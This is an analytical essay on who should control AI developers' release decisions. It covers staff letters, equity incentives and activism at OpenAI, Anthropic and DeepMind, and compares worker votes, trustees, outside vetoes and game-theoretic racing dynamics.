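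The letter is the closest any large AI developer has come to a staff vote on who should run the company, and about nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman. But they signed where their colleagues could see, and Altman might soon be their boss again. They also had to decide within a few days, while OpenAI seemed to be collapsing and the board had told them almost nothing.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the staff chose money over safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. There is reason for some caution about this finding because OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and the company published only a summary.

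People who sided with the old board also focus on whether Altman was honest. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, concludes that Altman lied to directors about what their colleagues had said to force one director out. Still, trust and safety are hard to separate here, because a board that learns about a product from Twitter can't judge beforehand whether it is safe to release.

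The employees therefore didn't knowingly vote for a dangerous model. But with Microsoft's help, they reversed the board's decision before they knew the reasons for it, even though the board had every formal power it needed. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they replaced directors to stop a release, since they can't make the staff stay.

### Why equity might push staff toward risk

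*Amoral Drift* offers a theory of what happened. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a company that limits its pollution, because it plans to make more money by letting the company pollute more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, since her few shares won't decide the outcome. The board foresees this and adopts the more polluting strategy itself to avoid a takeover.

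The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The chapter argues that this guards against the wrong people. Both companies also gave equity to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups profit from a rising share price as investors do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power, which an ordinary investor can't do.

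Equity changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of doubling the share price and a 20 percent chance of bankrupting the developer. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the launch succeeds and loses her job if it fails, so she has a reason to oppose it. A colleague with $5 million in shares would gain or lose $5 million, for an expected gain of $3 million. He also has little reason to fear unemployment, because other developers would hire him quickly.

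Neither engineer's calculation includes harm to other people. Paying staff entirely in cash would make them more careful about risks that could sink the company, but not about a model that helps a swindler empty a stranger's bank account if the developer loses nothing.

The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great power over everyone's pay. If the shares vest in three years, the condition also does little to restrain a researcher whose work might become dangerous in ten years.

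The chapter's explanation of November 2023 is, by its own account, speculative. Employees who wanted to protect their shares would have signed the letter, but so would employees who admired Altman or didn't want their team to break up. A better test of the theory would be what staff with valuable equity do when their company isn't about to collapse.

### Resignations and the right to warn

Six months after Altman's return, several of OpenAI's safety staff left, including Jan Leike and Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team together. The team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

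In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter known as *A Right to Warn*. The signers argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They wanted AI companies to let staff report dangers to the board, regulators and, if necessary, the public without retaliation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, places the letter amid a dispute over agreements that barred departing OpenAI employees from criticizing the company.

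They wanted to get information to people outside the companies, who could then act on it. They did not ask for votes, and they doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. That criticism would apply to Anthropic's trust as well as to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

Thirteen people signed the letter, far fewer than the 700 who signed one the previous November. But they had something to lose by criticizing their employers and, unlike the earlier signers, had no offer from Microsoft to fall back on. The letter is good evidence that some AI employees will take personal risks for public safety, though it is very weak evidence of what most of them would do.

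More recent protests have come from people still in their jobs. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees of the two companies had earlier urged them to join Anthropic in refusing two of the Pentagon's demands: permission to use their models for mass surveillance of Americans, and permission to use them for killing people without human oversight.

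Such appeals don't always succeed. In July 2026, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned over the company's Pentagon contract, Mission Local reports.

If workers' votes come with their jobs, each resignation over safety also removes a cautious voter, while people who are comfortable with the company's direction stay. A developer under worker control might therefore lose its most cautious voters just when the others were becoming less careful. However, people with a vote might have more reason to stay and argue.

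### The campaign over Leading the Future

The fullest record of staff pressure on an AI executive concerns politics. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, and that the group expected another $25 million from them in 2026. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates.

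Some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 another executive, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that no outside political group spoke for the company and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

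Ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much the group had distracted people at OpenAI, and that he had no plans to donate more. The second $25 million had not arrived by October.

OpenAI's position on state laws changed over the same months. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees told the company they were disappointed. OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one. Curi reports that it later gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent audits.

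It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depend mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi's sources also say that executives were responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, and that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable. The evidence of staff influence is strongest for the donation, because Brockman himself mentioned its effect on people at the company.

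The donation mattered less to Leading the Future than the campaign might suggest, because the group had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Employees may not have been given a full account of OpenAI's role. Transformer reports that the June statement left out Lehane's part in setting up the group, and that the head of an affiliated organization had described OpenAI as one of its "corporate funders". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

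None of these changes was a safety decision, since no one restricted or delayed a model. But these employees were campaigning for stronger laws on liability and audits, which would give outsiders more of the indirect control that Ellerman's theory relies on. Regulation is also a form of caution that costs the staff relatively little. If a law slows every developer equally, their shares may lose little value, whereas a delay at their company alone lets competitors move ahead.

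Staff pressure also has limits. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats the firings as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Revealing a danger and leaking a trade secret may break the same confidentiality rule. Managers decide how to punish each, though in a worker cooperative they would ultimately answer to the staff.

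### Who gives and who signs

Some OpenAI employees also used their own money to oppose their company's president politically. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by mid-July 2026, seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter rules for AI developers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and narrowly lost his race for Congress.

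Employees at other developers also gave mostly to supporters of regulation. Mission Local found that five Anthropic employees had given $2.2 million, more than twice what their chief executive gave, to Public First, another group that favors AI safeguards. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that employees donated to federal races.

These gifts count against a simple version of the amoral drift argument, since people who probably owned valuable shares gave money to support rules that might make those shares less valuable. Their equity may even have made the gifts possible. Someone with $20 million can give away $200,000, or resign, without much hardship. A new recruit with $200,000 in shares and a mortgage may find it harder to support caution, even though a delay would cost her far less money.

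But only 16 of OpenAI's more than 10,000 employees gave directly to Bores, and 17 to Scott Wiener, a California candidate who had written an earlier AI safety bill. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were a subset of workers with strong opinions, money and, presumably, job security.

A petition in July 2026 attracted more people. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask, taken soon after the petition appeared, that compares signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

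| Developer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable. The other 96 percent didn't necessarily disagree, since many employees may not have seen the petition or may avoid signing things. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, 267 did so anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). They may have feared how employers or colleagues would react.

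But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). It did not ask any company to slow down on its own, and noted that competition made doing so hard.

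About 3 percent of OpenAI's staff signed this petition, compared with over 90 percent who signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. The requests were very different, and employees in 2023 thought the company's survival was at stake. Still, the only action that nearly all of a leading developer's staff have joined was one to restore its chief executive. Most of the pressure for safety has come from a cautious minority.

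Employees' informal influence depends on how much a company would lose if the people complaining left. If all 350 of the OpenAI signers threatened to quit, the company could lose its chief scientist, and its managers would have to listen. In a staff election with equal votes, the same people would have 3.3 percent of the total. They could persuade others, and a formal vote would protect them from being ignored or fired. But unless many of their colleagues agreed with them, replacing informal pressure with elections could leave the most cautious employees with less influence than they have now.

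### What AI workers know

A practical reply to the philosopher's objection that affected people should decide is that they know too little about the technology. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras makes the case for workers on this ground in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), which argues that insiders learn about new capabilities much earlier than regulators do, so governments tend either to regulate clumsily or to let companies influence the rules.

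Ferreras contrasts AI with cars. A car has a clear use and a short list of possible safety features, so a regulator can require seat belts. AI developers keep changing what they are building and what it is for. She concludes that ethical judgment has to be part of those decisions as they are made, and that the people making the systems should have real power over them. She considers whistleblower protection inadequate and proposes giving workers a second chamber alongside the board.

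Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, adds that these workers are unusually hard to replace. One technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. The commentary argues that they can act faster than a legislature, that they know which fixes would backfire, and that they have less reason than executives to maximize the share price. It suggests they could ask for a representative on the board.

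The commentary also acknowledges that leaders control the budgets for training models, and that a single employee may be unable to stop a release. It cites Altman's return as an example of the staff's power. His return is fair evidence of that power, but it doesn't show whether staff would use it for safety.

Ferreras is right that employees know things outsiders need to know, but her argument doesn't easily justify equal votes. A researcher who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon may know more about that danger than any regulator, but a colleague who sells subscriptions probably doesn't. If knowledge were the reason for giving employees power, the researcher should have more of it than the salesperson. Ellerman avoids this difficulty by basing workers' votes on managers' authority over them, which applies equally to both.

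Employees' knowledge may also be more useful to the public if they can share it than if they can use it to vote on company decisions. *A Right to Warn* calls for employees to be free to tell outsiders about dangers, and a regulator or trustee could act on such a warning even if most of the staff favored a release. But outsiders must be able to understand the warning and respond in time. If they can't, Ferreras's case for giving power to employees is stronger.

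Employees' influence may not last if it depends on their scarce skills. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Researchers whose work a model can do lose much of their leverage, because their employer no longer fears that they will quit. Automation would not remove formal voting rights in the same way, at least for employees who kept their jobs. Employees who want lasting influence therefore have a good reason to ask for control rights now, while companies still need their skills.

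### Ginkgo's ten-vote shares

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company that engineers living cells, gave employees more formal power than AI developers do. Like AI developers, it does risky research. When it went public in 2021, it created a class of stock for employees with ten times the votes of common stock, according to *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for AI companies. Ginkgo also tried to build a culture of responsibility so that employees would use their votes wisely. The Collective Intelligence Project expected employees to gain majority control of the board over time.

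If employees' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, employees who hold one share in eleven, or about 9.1 percent, have as many votes as everyone else combined. A developer could therefore raise nearly all its capital from outsiders and still leave its employees in control.

However, Ginkgo's founders were employees too, and they could hold the same stock. Suppose founders own 8 percent of a company, other employees own 4 percent, and outsiders own 88 percent. If founders' and employees' shares carry ten votes each and outsiders' shares carry one, the founders hold 38.5 percent of the votes and the other employees 19.2 percent, for a combined 57.7 percent. The other employees could decide a vote when the founders and outsiders disagreed, but they could not elect the board by themselves.

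Ginkgo's arrangement fails the control-rights test even if its employees hold most of the votes, because each employee's votes depend on how many shares they own. It resembles founder control with a larger group of insiders more than a worker cooperative. The case shows that investors will accept such shares, but not that the shares make a company safer, because the Collective Intelligence Project gives no example of employees using their votes to stop a risky project.

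Ginkgo's later troubles would have made that harder to test. Its shares began trading at around $10 and had fallen below $1 by 2024, when it laid off a large part of its workforce. A lower price can give employees more votes. A company that grants a recruit $100,000 in ten-vote shares gives them 100,000 votes when the price is $10 and a million when it is $1. But a fall in price also makes jobs less secure and new customers more valuable, so employees at a struggling company may be less willing to turn down a dangerous contract even if they have more power to do so.

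The Collective Intelligence Project itself warns against relying too much on staff. It notes that employees don't always have the information they need, and may not act in the public interest when a small, elite group stands to make a lot of money. It wants AI companies to involve support staff as well as top engineers, and to consult the public on decisions that affect society.

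## Arrangements an AI developer could adopt

Supporters of giving AI developers' employees more formal power planned a conference at the Palace of Westminster for November 20, 2026. Democratic Intelligence's web page for the event, *AI*, lists Baroness Beeban Kidron of the House of Lords as host and institutes at Oxford and Harvard Law School as conveners. The organizers offered 100 places to policymakers, AI lab staff, union officials and scholars, and planned to finish with a public pledge. Ferreras, who co-founded the group coordinating the event, was due to co-chair the closing session, and Spain's labor minister, Yolanda Díaz, to speak at it.

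A pledge can't stop a release unless the developer turns it into a rule. The organizers already had more specific proposals in print. Díaz's ministry had commissioned a report from a committee that Ferreras chairs. *Towards a right to shape AI* (International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, 2026) sets out the report's main ideas, which include board seats for employees and joint decisions by workers and the board on AI systems used at work. A developer could also let its staff vote on a short list of safety decisions, require a trustee to follow voters' instructions, or give an outside body a veto.

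To compare these arrangements, suppose a developer with 1,000 employees is two weeks from releasing a model. Tests suggest the model could help an amateur break into hospital computer systems, and the safety team wants six months to fix it. The investors elected all seven directors, and both groups want to release the model on schedule. If the employees voted, 550 would choose the delay and 450 the release. Without any of these arrangements, the 550 can complain or resign, but they can't stop the release.

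### Directors elected by the staff

The most direct change is to give every employee one vote for the board, regardless of equity. If employees elect four of the seven directors, the developer passes the control-rights test. The directors, not the employees, vote on the release, and the four employee-elected directors can overrule the executives on that and anything else that comes before the board.

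Whether the 550 get their way depends on how the company counts the votes. If each seat goes to the candidate with a majority, they can fill all four seats, and the board stops the release by four votes to three. Under proportional representation, each side of the staff would get two seats. The two directors who favor release would then join the investors' three, and the board would approve it by five votes to two, even though workers elect most of the board and most workers oppose the release. If workers elected all seven directors, proportional representation would give the 550 four seats and the 450 three, enough for the 550's directors to stop the release.

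The Committee on Democracy at Work proposes less than this, with employees electing a third of the board at firms with 50 to 1,000 workers and half at larger ones. Neither share is a majority, and at this developer the investors' directors would easily outvote the employees' directors.

This design probably makes capital more expensive. It is also an imprecise way to control safety decisions, because staff elect directors for their views on pay, layoffs and strategy as well as safety. An employee who voted for a director because of his views on pay may discover only in the week of the release that the director wants to go ahead with it.

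The hospitals' patients still have no vote. The committee wants worker-directors to have ties to trade unions, partly so that they look beyond their own firm's interests. It also wants companies to identify everyone who works for them along the global supply chain, including data workers in poorer countries, with the aim of representing them. If 4,000 contractors labeled data for this developer and had equal votes, they would outnumber its employees four to one, and most would own no shares in it. Including them would change the electorate far more than union ties would. But contractors may need the developer's next order as much as an engineer needs its share price to rise, and they don't represent patients either.

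### Two chambers

Ferreras would leave the investors' board in place and add a second chamber elected by the workers. The company's main strategic decisions would need a majority in each chamber, and the two together would choose the top managers. She compares a firm governed only by shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. She accepts that worker cooperatives already provide the kind of structure she wants, but thinks two chambers would be a much smaller change for an existing corporation.

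This design fails the control-rights test because workers can't decide anything without the investors, but they can block a great deal. If the workers' chamber has 20 seats and reflects the staff's views, it votes 11 to 9 against the release. The investors' chamber votes for it, but the developer can't release the model without the approval of both chambers.

The result depends on which option needs approval. Suppose the danger comes to light after the model's release. If withdrawing the model counts as a strategic decision, it also needs both majorities, so the investors can keep the model on sale. An AI developer should therefore require two majorities to release a model and only one to halt it, which Ferreras's general proposal doesn't do.

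The main drawback is the risk of deadlock, especially over who should be chief executive. That disagreement could leave the company without effective leadership for months, whereas a disagreement over one model can end in a delay that both sides can accept. Investors would also factor the risk of a leadership deadlock into the company's valuation.

The Committee on Democracy at Work would apply the same dual-majority rule to European Works Councils, which represent employees of large companies that operate in several EU countries. These councils currently have the right to be informed and consulted. Under the proposal, the council and the company's board would both have to approve AI systems for purposes such as hiring, monitoring and evaluating staff. The company would pay for two experts a year to advise the council, one of them on AI.

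The proposed right covers the use of AI at work, not the sale of a model to the public. A developer with enough employees in Europe might need the council's consent to use a new model to evaluate its staff, but could sell the same model to the public without that consent.

A more basic difficulty is that everyone in both chambers may profit from the release. The House of Commons came to represent people who had to live under Parliament's laws, but nobody in either of Ferreras's chambers represents the hospitals. She argues that AI workers hold a variety of ethical concerns that society wants to bring into the design of these systems. This has some force here, since 550 employees are willing to accept a delay that would cost many of them money. Her other point, that more democratic companies would cooperate better with governments, is only a hope so far.

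### A short list of staff votes

Section 409(e) gives ESOP participants at private companies a vote on a few major events and leaves everything else to the trustee. A developer could use the same device for safety. Investors would go on electing the directors, but each employee would have one vote on decisions such as these:

- releasing a model that tests place above one of the company's danger thresholds
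- raising a threshold
- publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which nobody can take back once others have copied them
- changing the list

The staff could refuse any of these, but could not start a project or choose a director. In the hospital case, the 550 stop the release, assuming the tests put the model above a threshold.

A developer could also require a two-thirds majority to release a model. Any 334 employees could then block a release, even if the split were reversed and 550 people wanted to go ahead. This rule would suit a workforce whose most cautious members are a minority, as they seem to be at the leading developers, but it would also let a minority delay a useful medical model.

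Investors would probably give up less under this design than under the first two, because they keep control of the board and the choice of managers. Their risk is limited to the listed decisions.

Managers could get around a short list, however, much as a buyer can avoid an ESOP vote by buying a company's shares instead of its assets. The managers could call a launch a "research preview", or rerun the tests until the model scored just below the threshold. To make this harder, the list could define a release by how many people outside the company can use the model, and someone other than the managers could decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The list would still cover only the dangers its drafters had thought of.

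### A trustee who must follow instructions

In a democratic ESOP, the trustee votes all of the plan's shares as the employees direct. A developer could set up a trust with enough votes to elect and remove directors, and require its trustee to follow instructions in the same way. Those instructions could come from a vote of employees, users or members of the public.

Suppose the trust has 60 percent of the votes for directors and investors have 40 percent. The trustee asks the staff whether to replace directors who insist on the release, and 550 of the 1,000 staff say yes. If the trustee casts the whole block as the majority wants, the 550 control all 60 percent and can replace the board. If the trustee divides the block in proportion to the staff vote, 33 percent of all votes go against the directors and 27 percent go to them. With the investors' 40 percent, the directors survive by 67 to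 33. Under this proportional rule, the trust would need almost 91 percent of the votes before 55 percent of the staff could win.

The trustee also has to act within two weeks. In practice, the directors would probably have to back down because they would expect to lose their seats.

Investors have already accepted a trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, so they may tolerate a similar arrangement at other developers. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that companies built around a purpose trust usually need positive cash flow before they can take on debt or equity. It adds that a trust is hard to introduce late, when powerful people have an interest in the existing structure.

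Since the trust holds no retirement savings, its trustee would not face the conflict between following employees' instructions and complying with ERISA that makes democratic ESOPs legally uncertain. But a trustee who must follow the staff's instructions would not be independent of people who may own a lot of stock, and that independence is the best reason to have a trustee.

A developer could keep some of that independence by making the staff's instructions bind the trustee only when they call for caution. The trustee would have to hold a model back if the staff voted to, but could also hold one back when the staff wanted to release it. The trustee would then have to hold back the hospital model under the original split, and could still do so if the split were reversed. The disadvantage is that either group could delay a good model by mistake.

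### An outside body with a veto

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that an outside organization could hold one and use it as an emergency brake when a developer violates its mission in specified ways. The holder could also be a panel of citizens chosen by lottery, or a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public. The holder would have no power to hire managers, set pay or choose research projects. This is close to what Ellerman means by indirect control.

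The employees don't vote in this design. The outside body decides based on the tests, so it could stop a release that 900 employees supported or allow one that 900 opposed. The charter could, however, let a tenth of the staff refer any release to the body for review, so that a cautious minority could act on what it knows without having to win an election.

The Collective Intelligence Project notes that a council can also have a seat on the board or a contract with the company. One seat in seven would not stop the hospital model, and a contract would stop it only if it made the council's decisions binding. The group also proposes evaluation juries, in which experts would score the severity of a test result. Such a jury could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

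The developer would have to pay for members' time and training, but any delays would probably cost it far more in lost revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 people who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose among written principles for AI models rather than review releases, but a release panel could use the same training and terms.

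People chosen by lottery may not be able to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a panel of them would do better to decide how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to estimate the risk of a particular model. One Project's *How to Make AI* points out that citizens' assemblies in Ireland broke long political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. These examples are encouraging, but members could form a view on either question without access to a company's secret test results.

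The experts who brief a panel can also influence it. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and a federal AI center would probably help vet it. A panel with the power to stop a release should also hear from the developer's critics and any employees who want to warn the panel.

The government could hold the golden share itself. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, consider letting the government appoint one or a few directors of an AI developer, but not a majority. They compare this to a proposal to give bank regulators golden shares in the most important banks. They also raise the possibility of letting employees or AI safety organizations choose directors.

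The US government would have been an unreliable holder of a golden share in 2026. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. A golden share can only block decisions, so a government that wanted speed couldn't use it to force a release, but it would probably never use it to stop one either. A director appointed by the same government could do more harm by arguing and voting for speed.

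Randomly chosen citizens would probably start out more cautious. Austin cites polls in which 63 percent of Americans favored a pause in AI development and data center construction, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. People may answer a general question differently from one about a particular model, especially if that model could help treat an illness they have.

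The table shows what happens to the hospital model under each version, and how the result changes if 550 employees want to release it.

| Design | 550 employees want a delay | 550 employees want to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff elect four of seven directors by majority vote | Stopped | Released |
| Staff elect four of seven directors proportionally | Released | Released |
| Two chambers | Stopped | Released |
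| Listed staff vote, simple majority | Stopped | Released |
| Listed staff vote, two thirds needed to release | Stopped | Stopped |
| Trustee must follow the staff majority | Stopped | Released |
| Trustee must follow the staff only toward caution | Stopped | The trustee decides |
| Outside body with a veto | The outside body decides | The outside body decides |

### Secrecy and speed

People need to know what the tests found to vote sensibly on the hospital model, but detailed results could reveal trade secrets or help someone attack a hospital. If each person who reads the results has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.7 percent with seven directors, almost 10 percent with a panel of 100, and 63 percent with all 1,000 employees.

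A staff vote therefore needs a way to limit who sees the details. The employees could elect a committee of, say, ten people to read the full test results and recommend how to vote. Employees without the relevant expertise, such as salespeople, could then rely on colleagues who understood the tests. The committee would have a lot of influence, so the rest of the staff would need to be able to replace it.

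Two weeks is long enough for a board meeting or a staff ballot, but an outside panel would have to be in place already because its members need three months of training. The problem is worse for a global assembly. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favors in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but concedes that there may not be time for it.

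Separating general rules from urgent decisions is part of the answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do before an emergency, and that assemblies could later review what institutions did. A panel at a developer might set a limit in the spring on how much help a model may give with hacking, and the company would apply that limit to a model in the fall.

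Under any of these designs, managers should be able to withdraw a model immediately, because even a day may be too long to wait if attackers are already using it. They should need approval only to put it back on sale.

### Voters who hold equity

Even with equal votes, employees who own shares would lose money if a release were delayed. If the delay cut the share price by 5 percent, someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000. If 550 of 1,000 employees initially favored the delay and 51 of them changed their minds for that reason, the release would win by 501 votes to 499.

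A secret ballot would prevent managers and colleagues from punishing anyone for their vote. OpenAI's employees could not count on that protection when they signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023. The ballot would not remove the financial pressure, because if the delay passes, the employee loses the $100,000 however she voted.

The company could compensate its staff for the fall in the share price. If employees together owned $20 billion in shares, compensating them for a 5% fall would cost other shareholders $1 billion. Employees could then vote on the danger without worrying about their savings, but they would also lose no money by voting for a pointless delay. Covering half of the loss might be a reasonable compromise. Excluding the largest shareholders from the vote would be cheaper, but they may include the researchers who know most about the model, and employees would no longer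 have equal votes.

An outside panel avoids the problem if its members own no shares in AI companies. They should also agree not to work for the developer for some years after leaving the panel, because the prospect of a well-paid job there could influence them much as owning shares would.

### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have experimented with asking the public for advice. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In the forums, members of the public discuss questions about Meta's products, and the Anthropic project used public input to write principles for a model to follow. Neither gave the public a vote on whether to release a model.

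OpenAI invited proposals for involving representative groups of people in discussions about how AI should behave. According to *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the results would bind OpenAI only if it chose, and the invitation avoided questions central to OpenAI's profits, such as who decides when to release new versions. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* also argues that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions and looked more like market research.

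That criticism is fair, because a company that can ignore advice has not given anyone control. Advice can still be useful, since a company may not know that a model's behavior offends people until it asks them. The closest thing to a binding outside body at one of these companies is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow. Its members are appointed experts, and it deals with posts on Meta's platforms, not with whether Meta should release an AI model.

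The Collective Intelligence Project wants something like a more democratic successor to the Oversight Board, but leaves open whether its decisions would be binding. The group's partners have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*. A developer would probably be much less willing to accept a binding council than an advisory one, but an advisory council could not stop the hospital model.

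### Rivals who are not bound

Suppose the 550 win and the developer delays its model for six months, but a competitor releases an equally dangerous one after two months. The hospitals gain those two months to protect themselves, and the cautious developer may lose customers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard this as a basic limit on what one company's governance can achieve. They add that a more profit-oriented rival may find it easier to raise money and attract engineers.

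Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made "morally binding" commitments to one another at the White House, centered on internal controls and independent audits. Austin explains that the agreement appears to let the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, after they had complained that antitrust law was an obstacle. But the administration could still threaten them with antitrust enforcement if it disliked what they agreed.

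OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They modeled it on the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin notes that the brokerage organization answers to a federal regulator, while the AI companies' body has no equivalent regulator overseeing it.

Whether one developer's veto can help depends partly on why its rivals are racing. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compare the race to a stag hunt, a game where hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he expects the others to leave.

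Suppose two developers each get 4 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* points from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from racing. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. So both may race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down, even though each would get more if both did.

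A binding veto could increase that trust, because a charter that lets an outside panel stop a release is harder to go back on than a chief executive's promise to slow down. If the veto raised a rival's estimate of *p* from 50 to 70 percent, slowing down would become the rival's better choice. A staff vote would reassure the rival less if it suspected that employees would vote with their share price in mind.

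The argument fails if racing alone is worth more than slowing down together. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, a developer would do better to race whatever its rival did, and one developer's veto would only give the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more, because a temporary lead might end in disaster for everyone, including the leader. A developer that thought the danger was small, or that a lead would be permanent, would disagree.

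Even in a stag hunt, developers need to be able to check on one another. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough to reassure a rival, because the labs would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. They want a witness that all sides trust, and propose a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. A panel that one developer selected and paid would have the same weakness as the evaluators it hires.

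Governments could instead change the rivals' incentives. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could offer companies with stronger governance lighter regulation or preference for public contracts. At the extreme, only companies with an approved structure could develop advanced AI, perhaps under a federal charter. That would bind every developer in the country, but not those abroad. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry most that such structures would give regulators a false sense of security and lead them to oversee companies too loosely. An inspector who knew that the staff could veto a release might not ask to see the hospital tests, even if the vote to go ahead had passed by only 501 to 499.
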